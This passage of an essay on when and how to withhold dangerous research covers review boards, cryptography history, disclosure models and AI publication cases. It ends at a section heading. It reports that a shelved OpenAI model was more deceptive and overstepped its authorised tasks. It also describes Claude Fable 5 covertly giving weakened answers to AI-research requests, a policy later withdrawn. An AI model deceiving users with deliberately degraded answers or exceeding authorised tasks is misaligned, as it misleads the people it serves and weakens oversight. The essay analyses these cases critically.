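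A laboratory can allow for the curse without talking to the others. Its decision to release matters only if all the others have held back, and their holding back is evidence that it is being too optimistic. It should therefore release the result only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by a clear margin, which should grow with the number of laboratories. If the laboratories can communicate, they could also take a majority vote. With the same 10% error rate, the vote would go wrong only if at least three of the five were wrong at once, and the chance of that is under 1%. This holds only if their mistakes are independent. A vote won't help much if all five rely on the same faulty report.

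The curse can also keep harmless research from being published. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a harmless result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that someone blocks it is again 41%. So the curse is a reason against letting the most extreme opinion decide, and against giving every member of a review board a veto, but not a reason for secrecy in general.

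It also allows people to keep disagreeing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher who loses a vote can keep arguing for publication, as long as she doesn't publish the result herself.

Sometimes even that is too much deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the relevant group might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes further, arguing that people already face so much pressure to conform that a general rule of deference would mostly hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues grant that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm over history, but reply that the curse can still be real,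 since it may have offset an excessive respect for authority.

How much weight to give others' decision to hold back depends on their reasons. If five independent laboratories have studied a method and four think it too dangerous to publish, the fifth should take that seriously. But if an employee wants to reveal that her company has concealed failed safety tests, her colleagues' silence is weak evidence that she would do harm, because they may be afraid of losing their jobs.

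Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) adds that society often catches such mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Releasing a model's weights is a good example, because nobody can recall the copies.

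### Ciphers, bird flu and proteins

Scientists in other fields have tried several kinds of review. After Diffie, Hellman and others published their work on public-key cryptography, the NSA looked for a way to see new papers before they appeared. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a study group, which proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author could publish anyway. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had already experienced compulsory secrecy in 1978, when the government briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions.

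The scheme went ahead, and some researchers sent in their papers. It had no legal force, and open research on cryptography continued to grow. It is hard to tell whether the scheme prevented any harm, since the public wouldn't hear about a paper that its author had quietly dropped. Its obvious defect was that the main reviewer, the NSA, had a conflict of interest, because part of its job was to break codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 raise a similar worry. The US government was a sensible body to tell, but some of its agencies could use such weaknesses, while others need to repair them.

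The best-known review in biology concerned bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on forms of the H5N1 virus they had produced that could spread between mammals. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security experts that could advise the journals but not compel them. That December, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

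The board reversed that advice about three months later. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the missing details only with people who needed them. In March, after considering revised versions and new information, the board voted to support publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

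The board deserves credit for changing its advice after new evidence, and the published votes show how divided its members were about Fouchier's paper. But Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing it, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted, and that some of the experts who briefed the board did similar research themselves. He had lost the vote, so he was hardly neutral, but his second complaint would be a serious one under the National Academies' standards. Armstrong similarly criticizes flu researchers for relying on internal reviews and on colleagues with closely aligned priorities.

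The review also came late. By the time the board met, the teams had done the experiments, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. If the board had reviewed the work before it began, it could have asked whether anyone should do it.

A more recent case offers a way to share the missing details. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, examined the software that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA and found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways it sometimes missed. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing in *Science*, though the improved versions still didn't catch everything.

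The paper leaves out the sensitive data, just as two papers in 2013 left out the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin. But this time the researchers gave the data to a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which reviews requests for access. People who want access have to say who they are and what they intend to do.

Unlike simple redaction, this arrangement lets researchers with a good reason check the work, and it prevents the original team, led from Microsoft, from deciding which of its competitors or critics may see the data. The custodian could still be too strict or fail to spot a dishonest applicant, and it needs money and staff for as long as the data are dangerous. But this is better than having to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody, as the bird flu board did.

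### Reviewing AI research

AI researchers began to discuss review seriously after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner where the Partnership on AI and OpenAI asked guests to act as an imaginary company's review panel. Afterwards, 20 researchers answered a short survey. Some thought openness was almost always best, others favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field became less open, laboratories should follow a common standard.

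A larger survey later that year found more support for review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a general description of the methods.

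The Partnership on AI then issued six recommendations. Broadly, it asked researchers to write about possible harms, research leaders to consider those harms earlier and reward staff who identified them, and journals and conferences to make them part of peer review. The recommendations were mostly about academic papers and did little to settle who should decide whether a company releases a commercial model.

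That question came up in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

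Several experts approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, also welcomed it, but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight.

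Baronchelli and Barez judge different things. If the tests were sound, OpenAI was right to hold the model back. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so releasing the model would have given the public no more say. A proceduralist can approve of the decision and still object to how OpenAI made it. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had withheld a model that worked well, since the public would lose more and OpenAI might have more to gain from keeping it.

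AI companies may soon face some outside checking. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before it is settled what they should check. It is also unclear whether they will examine decisions to withhold research, or only how companies manage the risks of what they build and release.

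### How a review can fail

The auditors will also be working for companies that chose them. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a conflict of interest, a problem accountants have long faced. Barez worries that companies might shape outside evaluation for their own benefit. It would help if someone else appointed and paid the auditors, or if companies had to change them regularly. Complete independence is harder to achieve, since many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them, used to work there or hope to.

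Another objection is that review takes time. Take the laboratory that produces twenty results a year, one of them dangerous, and suppose that society loses 4 units for each harmless result it goes without for a year. If every review takes three months, the nineteen harmless results lose 1 unit each, or 19 in total. If a quick check can clear fifteen of them within a few days, the loss falls to about 4. The Partnership on AI recommends a fast route like this for low-risk work, partly because researchers may avoid a review that is too cumbersome. But if the quick check also clears the dangerous result, the laboratory would have done better to give every result the three-month review.

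Delay is more serious when defenders need the information. A three-month delay may not matter much for a theoretical paper, but it could be disastrous for a paper describing a flaw that criminals are already using. A good procedure would let the laboratory warn the people who can repair the flaw while the reviewers are still considering publication.

Review can also become a formality. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that researchers could write such statements afterwards to avoid rejection, turning them into an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It also warned that readers may examine work less carefully once a respected institution has approved it, in which case a superficial review would be worse than no review.

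One sign of a real review is that it sometimes changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues note that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year after consulting ethics advisers. The bird flu board changed its own advice. A company could publish how often its reviewers disagreed with managers about whether to release something, and whose view prevailed. If they never disagree, either the managers have excellent judgement or the reviewers agree too easily, and outsiders would have reason to look more closely.

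The Montreal institute's most troubling warning is that rules for responsible release can hide self-interest. People who control publication and have a stake in a model might suppress research that exposes its risks and call this an "alternative release strategy". They would avoid being accused of censorship because they had followed the rules. The Partnership on AI describes a similar scenario, in which a company adopts a restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property but says the purpose is responsible publication.

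Summit could do this by sending its method to a respected panel, obtaining approval for a year of secrecy and citing the panel whenever anyone questioned its motives. If the panel was independent and the method was dangerous, this wouldn't make the secrecy wrong, since Haven would have received the same approval. The loophole matters when the method is harmless, because a panel that sees only Summit's summary of the danger may still approve the secrecy. The panel therefore needs access to the method and the right to consult people who would benefit from publication. It also needs to hear about results that Summit withholds without claiming any danger, or Summit could avoid review by not making that claim.

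The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends exposing abuse through a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons for each rejection, and a way for authors to appeal. Attackers might use a detailed list of dangerous work to learn where to look. A laboratory could instead publish the number of results it has withheld and the broad reasons, and let an outside reviewer check the full list in confidence.

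Even a perfectly independent panel still has to estimate the consequences of secrecy, and independence alone won't give its members good answers.

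## How secrecy wears away trust

The sum for withholding includes a one-off loss of trust, C. Much of this loss arises because outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is hiding something dangerous or something embarrassing. Economists have studied the same problem in companies that choose what to tell investors, and one of their models gives a rough idea of how much suspicion an honest laboratory should expect.

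### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose every developer has one result, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each developer wants outsiders to think as highly of its result as possible, and can either publish it or stay silent. If nobody has a good excuse for silence, outsiders might begin by assuming that a hidden result is average, at 0.5. Every developer with a better result then publishes, so the hidden results now average 0.25. Developers with results above 0.25 then publish too, and so on, until only those with the worst results have nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

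Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down if some silence is innocent. Managers in his model sometimes have no news to report, and investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news. A safety reason for silence has the same effect. Suppose that a share q of developers have one, and stay silent however good their results are. The others publish results above some threshold t and hide the rest. The silent developers are then a mixture of q who have a safety reason, with an average quality of 0.5, and (1 − q)t who are hiding bad results, with an average of t/2. A developer whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average quality of everything hidden:

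t = [0.5q + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

The solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q)

| Developers with a real safety reason (q) | Others hide results below (t) | Developers hiding bad results | Silent developers with a real safety reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 22% | 32% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 71% |

When one developer in ten has a real safety reason for staying silent, about two thirds of the silent developers are hiding bad results. The honest ones have results that average 0.5, but outsiders who reason correctly value them at only 0.24. When half of developers have a safety reason, outsiders value a hidden result at 0.41, so the honest ones lose much less. But developers without a safety reason can then hide some results that they would previously have had to publish.

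The model assumes that developers can't fake a published result and that publishing has no downside for them. It also assumes that outsiders know q but can't check anyone's reasons, and that a safety reason is no more likely for a good result than for a bad one. The last assumption is doubtful in AI, where the most capable models are often the most dangerous. If the results withheld for safety averaged 0.9 instead of 0.5, then at q = 10% developers without a safety reason would hide everything below 0.35, because outsiders would take silence as a possible sign of an impressive result. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, notes that some observers see Anthropic's emphasis on the dangers of its restricted Mythos models as an attempt to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology.

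Real audiences are also less consistent than the model's. In an experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who had to guess it. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. This suggests that a company can profit from silence until its audience learns.

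Other experiments found that people dislike secrecy itself. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton reported in 2016 that people trusted those who chose to hide personal information less than those who admitted to something unsavoury. People looked worse even when they hid flattering facts, such as giving blood. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published survey experiments on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Frankness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. These experiments are only a rough guide to how withholding research affects trust, because none of them tested it and people may accept that the details of such research are dangerous.

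In August 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thinks AI companies could win trust back by delivering benefits such as a cure for cancer, and that marketing won't help. Benefits would probably help, but they would show that the companies are capable, not that they are candid. The history of a cipher from the 1970s suggests that people can use a good product for years and still suspect its makers.

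### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The bureau published the design in 1975 and then adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks around the world came to use.

Anyone could read how DES worked, but IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain some of their design choices. The cipher depends on eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes, which scramble a message by replacing each group of six bits with four. Critics wondered whether the NSA had chosen the numbers so that it could secretly break the cipher. They also thought the 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman argued that a wealthy agency could build a machine to try every possible key. In 1978 a Senate committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM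 that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. The committee published only a summary, so critics couldn't check its findings.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new way to attack ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but DES held up surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. Even slight changes to the S-boxes usually made DES weaker.

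Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained why in 1994. The team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes, the tables that attracted so much suspicion, to strengthen the cipher against it. The NSA also knew about the attack. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers. Coppersmith wrote that this would have weakened the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed" in cryptography.

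The critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, though their suspicion was reasonable. IBM and the NSA had done excellent work and had a real reason for silence, but outsiders could not tell this from sabotage.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years before it was rediscovered, far longer than most AI laboratories could hope to keep a finding secret. The secrecy may have helped the NSA read other countries' messages, though outsiders can't tell how much. It also left other cipher designers unaware of a danger they could have guarded against. The Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, proved badly vulnerable to the technique.

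### Dual_EC_DRBG

In a later case the suspicion proved justified. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, and in 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve common in cryptography, and the standard didn't adequately explain where the points came from.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG could have a hidden relationship. Anyone who knew it could predict all of the generator's later output from about 32 bytes of it. Shumow and Ferguson couldn't tell whether anyone did know it, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times linked this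 effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that RSA Security had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

The NSA influenced two public standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that contained unexplained numbers. In DES the numbers protected users, while in Dual_EC_DRBG they almost certainly gave the NSA a back door. Until someone found independent evidence, outsiders had little basis for treating the two differently.

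Distrust also spread to work unrelated to the generator. In 2013 NIST proposed adjusting the security settings of SHA-3, a new standard for making digital fingerprints of files. SHA-3's designers considered the change reasonable, but it became controversial after the Snowden reports, and NIST went back to the original settings. In 2014 outside experts who reviewed NIST's procedures urged it to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA.

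In the model, a scandal like this makes outsiders think fewer silences are innocent. If they used to think that half of developers had a real reason for silence and now think only a tenth do, they value a hidden result at 0.24 instead of 0.41. The lower value applies to every developer who stays silent, including those who had no part in the scandal.

This history matters for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA called the weaknesses "a significant threat" to the cryptography that keeps sensitive information safe in a notice of its own. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. The public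 is being asked to switch to new NIST standards on the advice of an agency that won't explain its warning in full. But people don't have to rely on the NSA alone. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) had recommended continuing the switch two days before the notices, and it gave its reasons publicly.

### DeepMind's rules and OpenAI's missing papers

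AI companies also create suspicion through what they don't disclose. The public learned about DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers from researchers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting, and one of them could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

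An embargo on every strategic paper is a poor way to hide bad news, because good and bad papers wait equally long. Choosing which papers to publish at all is more worrying. If the researchers were right that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, it acted like the developers in the model who hide results below t. DeepMind's reply that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year doesn't address this concern. A company that hides everything below 0.24 can still publish a lot, but the average quality of its published work will be 0.62, compared with 0.5 for all its work. Readers who don't allow for this will think its work is better than it is.

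In October 2026 OpenAI released 376 research results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its silence on cryptography attracted attention. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, highlighted the question of where the cryptography was. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, according to several sources, OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could break the widely used cipher RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that people then mistook six Google mathematics papers for the breakthrough, although an executive at a hardware-wallet company explained that they "didn't break anything".

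The people who found the gap suspicious were partly right, since the companies later confirmed that they had found weaknesses. The factoring rumour, which also depended on leaks, remains unconfirmed because the companies haven't named the affected cryptography. But a company that publishes freely in every neighbouring field should expect people to notice when it stops. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published that July, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing harmless findings is good policy, but it makes secrecy about the next finding look more alarming.

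### Claude Fable 5

When researchers openly refuse to share something, people learn that it exists and can look for it elsewhere. Withholding it secretly avoids suspicion until someone finds out. Suppose researchers lose 3 units of trust by admitting to a restriction, as in the earlier sum, and 20 if a hidden one is exposed. Hiding a restriction then loses them less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 15%.

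In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted model Claude Mythos 5. Fable openly declined some requests about security, biology and chemistry, or passed them to a less capable model and told the user. But when someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems used to train it, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings.

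Anthropic had described this in the system card, the technical document it published with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. So the company disclosed the general rule but hid each use of it, much as police announce that they carry out raids but don't say when. The reason is similar too, since people who know they have hit a limit can try to get round it. A defender could add that very few users would be affected, and that critics learned about the policy from Anthropic itself.

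Users need to know whether they can rely on an answer. Suppose that Fable weakens 2% of its answers to a machine-learning researcher and that 8% of the rest are poor for ordinary reasons. When she gets a poor answer, the chance that Fable weakened it on purpose is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08), or about 20%. She may waste days looking for a mistake in her own work, when an open refusal would have taken only a few seconds of her time. She also has a complaint like those in Scanlon's expression cases, because the weakened answer looks like an honest attempt to help.

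AI researchers and developers protested at once, and some accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had backed down by 10 June, the day after the launch. In a post the next day, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic had told Wired it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Fable would now refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and tell the user either way.

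The hidden limit was a mistake by almost any standard. Anthropic had published the rule, so exposure was almost certain, and it lost trust for being secretive while keeping very little secret. Its quick reversal of the secrecy counts in its favour, but it kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely. *Behold Mythos!* objects that Anthropic is stopping developers from using its model to build competing technology, and compares this to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write rival software. Telling users about the limit ended the deception but didn't settle whether Anthropic should limit AI research at all.

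### Withholding that outsiders can check

A laboratory can keep a dangerous result secret and still let outsiders check some of its claims, so it doesn't have to choose between publishing the result and asking everyone to trust it.

The easiest method is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work out an unpredictable file from its fingerprint, or find two files with the same one. Haven could publish the fingerprint of its report today and the report next year. Anyone could then check that the report existed a year earlier and that Haven hadn't changed it. Haven could do the same with its predictions about misuse and rediscovery, so that it couldn't rewrite them later to make its decision look wiser.

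Publishing a file's fingerprint keeps the file secret only if its contents are hard to guess. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a fingerprint of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known about it. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), someone used AI models to guess titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before making the fingerprint. But even a fingerprint that can't be guessed doesn't show that a result is correct or dangerous, or that its owner will ever reveal it. A dishonest laboratory could also publish fingerprints of several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

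A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google used one in March 2026, when its researchers found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimate in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, about a twentieth of the earlier requirement. Google published these estimates but withheld the quantum circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack. Babbush and Neven point out that unfounded claims about such attacks can themselves damage confidence in a cryptocurrency, so people needed a way to verify this one.

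For the proof, Google wrote a program that took a secret circuit, tested it on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used. Special software then produced a mathematical certificate that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit. Symbolic Software (2026) considered this a reasonable approach to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

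Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits produced a certificate for a circuit that seemed better than Google's, though it had no such circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited mistakes in Google's program, one of which let a circuit use the operations that take the most resources without the program counting them. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. The company could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program, so openness about the check made up for some of the secrecy about the circuit.

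The secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had planned to publish them in full until others questioned whether this was wise. The proof was a compromise, and Google's team didn't expect it to protect the circuits for even a year, because their own earlier papers contained the key ideas. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of similar size that he had worked out partly from those papers. One of them used about 1.9 million of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.1 million in Google's equivalent, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

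Gidney now thinks "We should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find, and that criminals learn whom to threaten. These are good objections to using such a proof to keep a secret for long, but the proof was more successful at its intended purpose of letting outsiders check Google's claim while the circuits were secret. Schrottenloher's work then supported the claim independently. Two months of secrecy may still be useful if defenders need only a few weeks, though replacing the cryptography in cryptocurrencies will take far longer.

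Not every claim suits this method. A program can check whether a circuit gives the right answers, but not whether a model would help a novice make a virus. An ability to factor the large numbers used in RSA would be easier to demonstrate. A laboratory could let a critic choose one of these numbers, then return its prime factors without revealing how it found them. Weaknesses that only somewhat reduce the resources an attack needs are harder to demonstrate this way.

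In November 2026, DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found more efficient attacks on old 1024-bit RSA keys, but it is unclear whether DeepMind used a proof or a commitment for this work. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that one attack forges signatures more efficiently and another factors keys more efficiently. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, put the number of queries needed for a single forgery at four billion. Such figures help readers judge how serious an attack is, but they don't prove that it works. DeepMind had less reason to keep its methods secret than Google had with elliptic curves, because RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

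When no program can check a claim, trusted reviewers may be able to. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of NIST's new standards. Two weeks later they published their assessment through CIRG, confirming that the theoretical advance mattered but estimating that an attack on even the weakest settings of the new standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is far too many to be practical. Their assessment was more useful than Anthropic's assurance alone would have been, because the reviewers knew the field and explained their reasoning.

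The case also shows that such a review is hard to keep quiet. Aaronson describes Hoskinson as one of many cryptographers who had been briefed, and rumours spread well before the paper came out. Since the attack posed no imminent danger, Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic didn't release the paper as soon as the rumours began. Two weeks of expert checking is a plausible reason, but Anthropic could have announced at the start that a review was under way and when it would end.

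If 10% of developers in the model have a real safety reason and reviewers can confirm it for nine in ten of them, outsiders value the confirmed developers' hidden results at 0.5. Only about 1% of the remaining developers have a safety reason, so they can hide only results below about 0.09, down from 0.24. Honest developers gain, and others have less room to use safety as an excuse. This depends on the reviewers being hard to fool, because confirmation soon becomes worthless if developers can get a harmless result approved by exaggerating its danger.

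A laboratory can also promise to publish on a fixed date. People are likely to be less suspicious of silence that will end, and a developer gains less by hiding a bad result if everyone will see it in six months. Trail of Bits describes a common practice among computer-security researchers of publishing the technical details of a flaw 30 days after a fix is available, which gives people time to install it. A laboratory's promise is more credible if someone else holds a copy of the result and will release it on the promised date unless independent reviewers agree to a delay.

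The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI uses few of these measures. The companies told the government, but Anthropic's published text contains no fingerprint or proof, names no independent reviewer and sets no date for releasing the methods. Some of this caution is understandable, because a proof would have to state which cryptography is weak. But a fingerprint made with random characters would show only that the report existed by the day the companies published the fingerprint, without revealing the discovery dates they want to keep secret. The companies could also promise to reconsider publication once their own systems have moved to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and name the outsiders who will help them decide.

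## What false alarms cost

Outside checks can confirm that a laboratory has the result it describes, but the result may still be less dangerous than the laboratory feared. Anyone who openly withholds research for safety is also warning people that publishing it would be dangerous. If the warning is a false alarm, people lose whatever they spent or gave up because of it, and they may be slower to believe the next warning, which could be correct.

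### When a warning is worthwhile

Suppose Haven isn't sure that its method is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss if the danger is real and Haven says nothing, and F the cost of a false alarm, such as wasted precautions and the lost benefits of a harmless method. Saying nothing loses pL on average, while warning people loses (1 − p)F. Haven should therefore warn them when

p > F / (F + L)

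If L is 90 and F is 10, the threshold is 0.10. Haven should warn people about a method that has a 15% chance of being dangerous, even though the warning will probably be wrong. A false alarm is therefore not in itself evidence of bad judgement, and a laboratory that never raised one would probably be missing real dangers.

A false alarm also has a credibility cost, K, if people take later warnings less seriously. The threshold then becomes

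p > (F + K) / (F + K + L)

With K at 20, it rises from 0.10 to 30/120, or 0.25, and Haven should no longer issue the warning. (K is different from C, the loss of trust in the earlier sum, which Haven suffers whether or not it is right about the danger.)

K depends on how people respond to the next warning. Suppose that warning has the same stakes and an 80% chance of being right. People who ignore it lose 90 if it is right and save 10 if it is wrong, so their expected net loss is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70. K is therefore 20 if one false alarm makes people about 29 percentage points more likely to ignore the next warning. Most of that loss falls on the public and on other laboratories, whose warnings people also stop believing. A laboratory that enjoys the publicity and ignores these losses will warn too often.

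But a laboratory can also lose credibility by missing a danger. If that loss is worth another 20, the threshold falls to 30/140, or about 0.21. Haven can lower it much more by warning only the people who would have to build defences. If a private false alarm wastes work worth 2 and loses credibility worth 1, the threshold is 3/93, or about 0.03. Haven might then be right to tell a few software makers about a danger that is too speculative to announce publicly.

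### How listeners should respond

Listeners often can't tell whether a warning comes from a careful source or from one that exaggerates for publicity. Suppose a careful source's alarms are right 80% of the time, a promotional source's are right 20% of the time, and listeners initially think there is a 60% chance that the source is careful. For them, the chance that its first alarm is right is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

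If the alarm proves false, listeners should suspect that the source is promotional. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is careful falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

The chance that its next alarm is right is then 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.36. A company that takes precautions only when a danger is more likely than not would have acted on the first alarm but would ignore the second.

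| What listeners have learned | Chance the source is careful | Chance its next alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 56% |
| One alarm was false | 27% | 36% |
| Two alarms were false | 9% | 25% |
| One alarm was right | 86% | 71% |
| The source withheld a result and no harm followed | 58% | 55% |

The last row covers the case where nobody finds out whether the danger was real, assuming that withholding prevents nine in ten of the harms that would otherwise occur. A year without harm is weak evidence of a false alarm here too, so it should lower listeners' belief in the next alarm only from 56% to 55%. Listeners who mistake it for proof will lower their belief to 36%, and may punish a laboratory that prevented a disaster.

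Calling something a false alarm requires evidence that the danger wasn't real, such as a test of the withheld result or its eventual release without the predicted harm.

### Evidence from weather warnings

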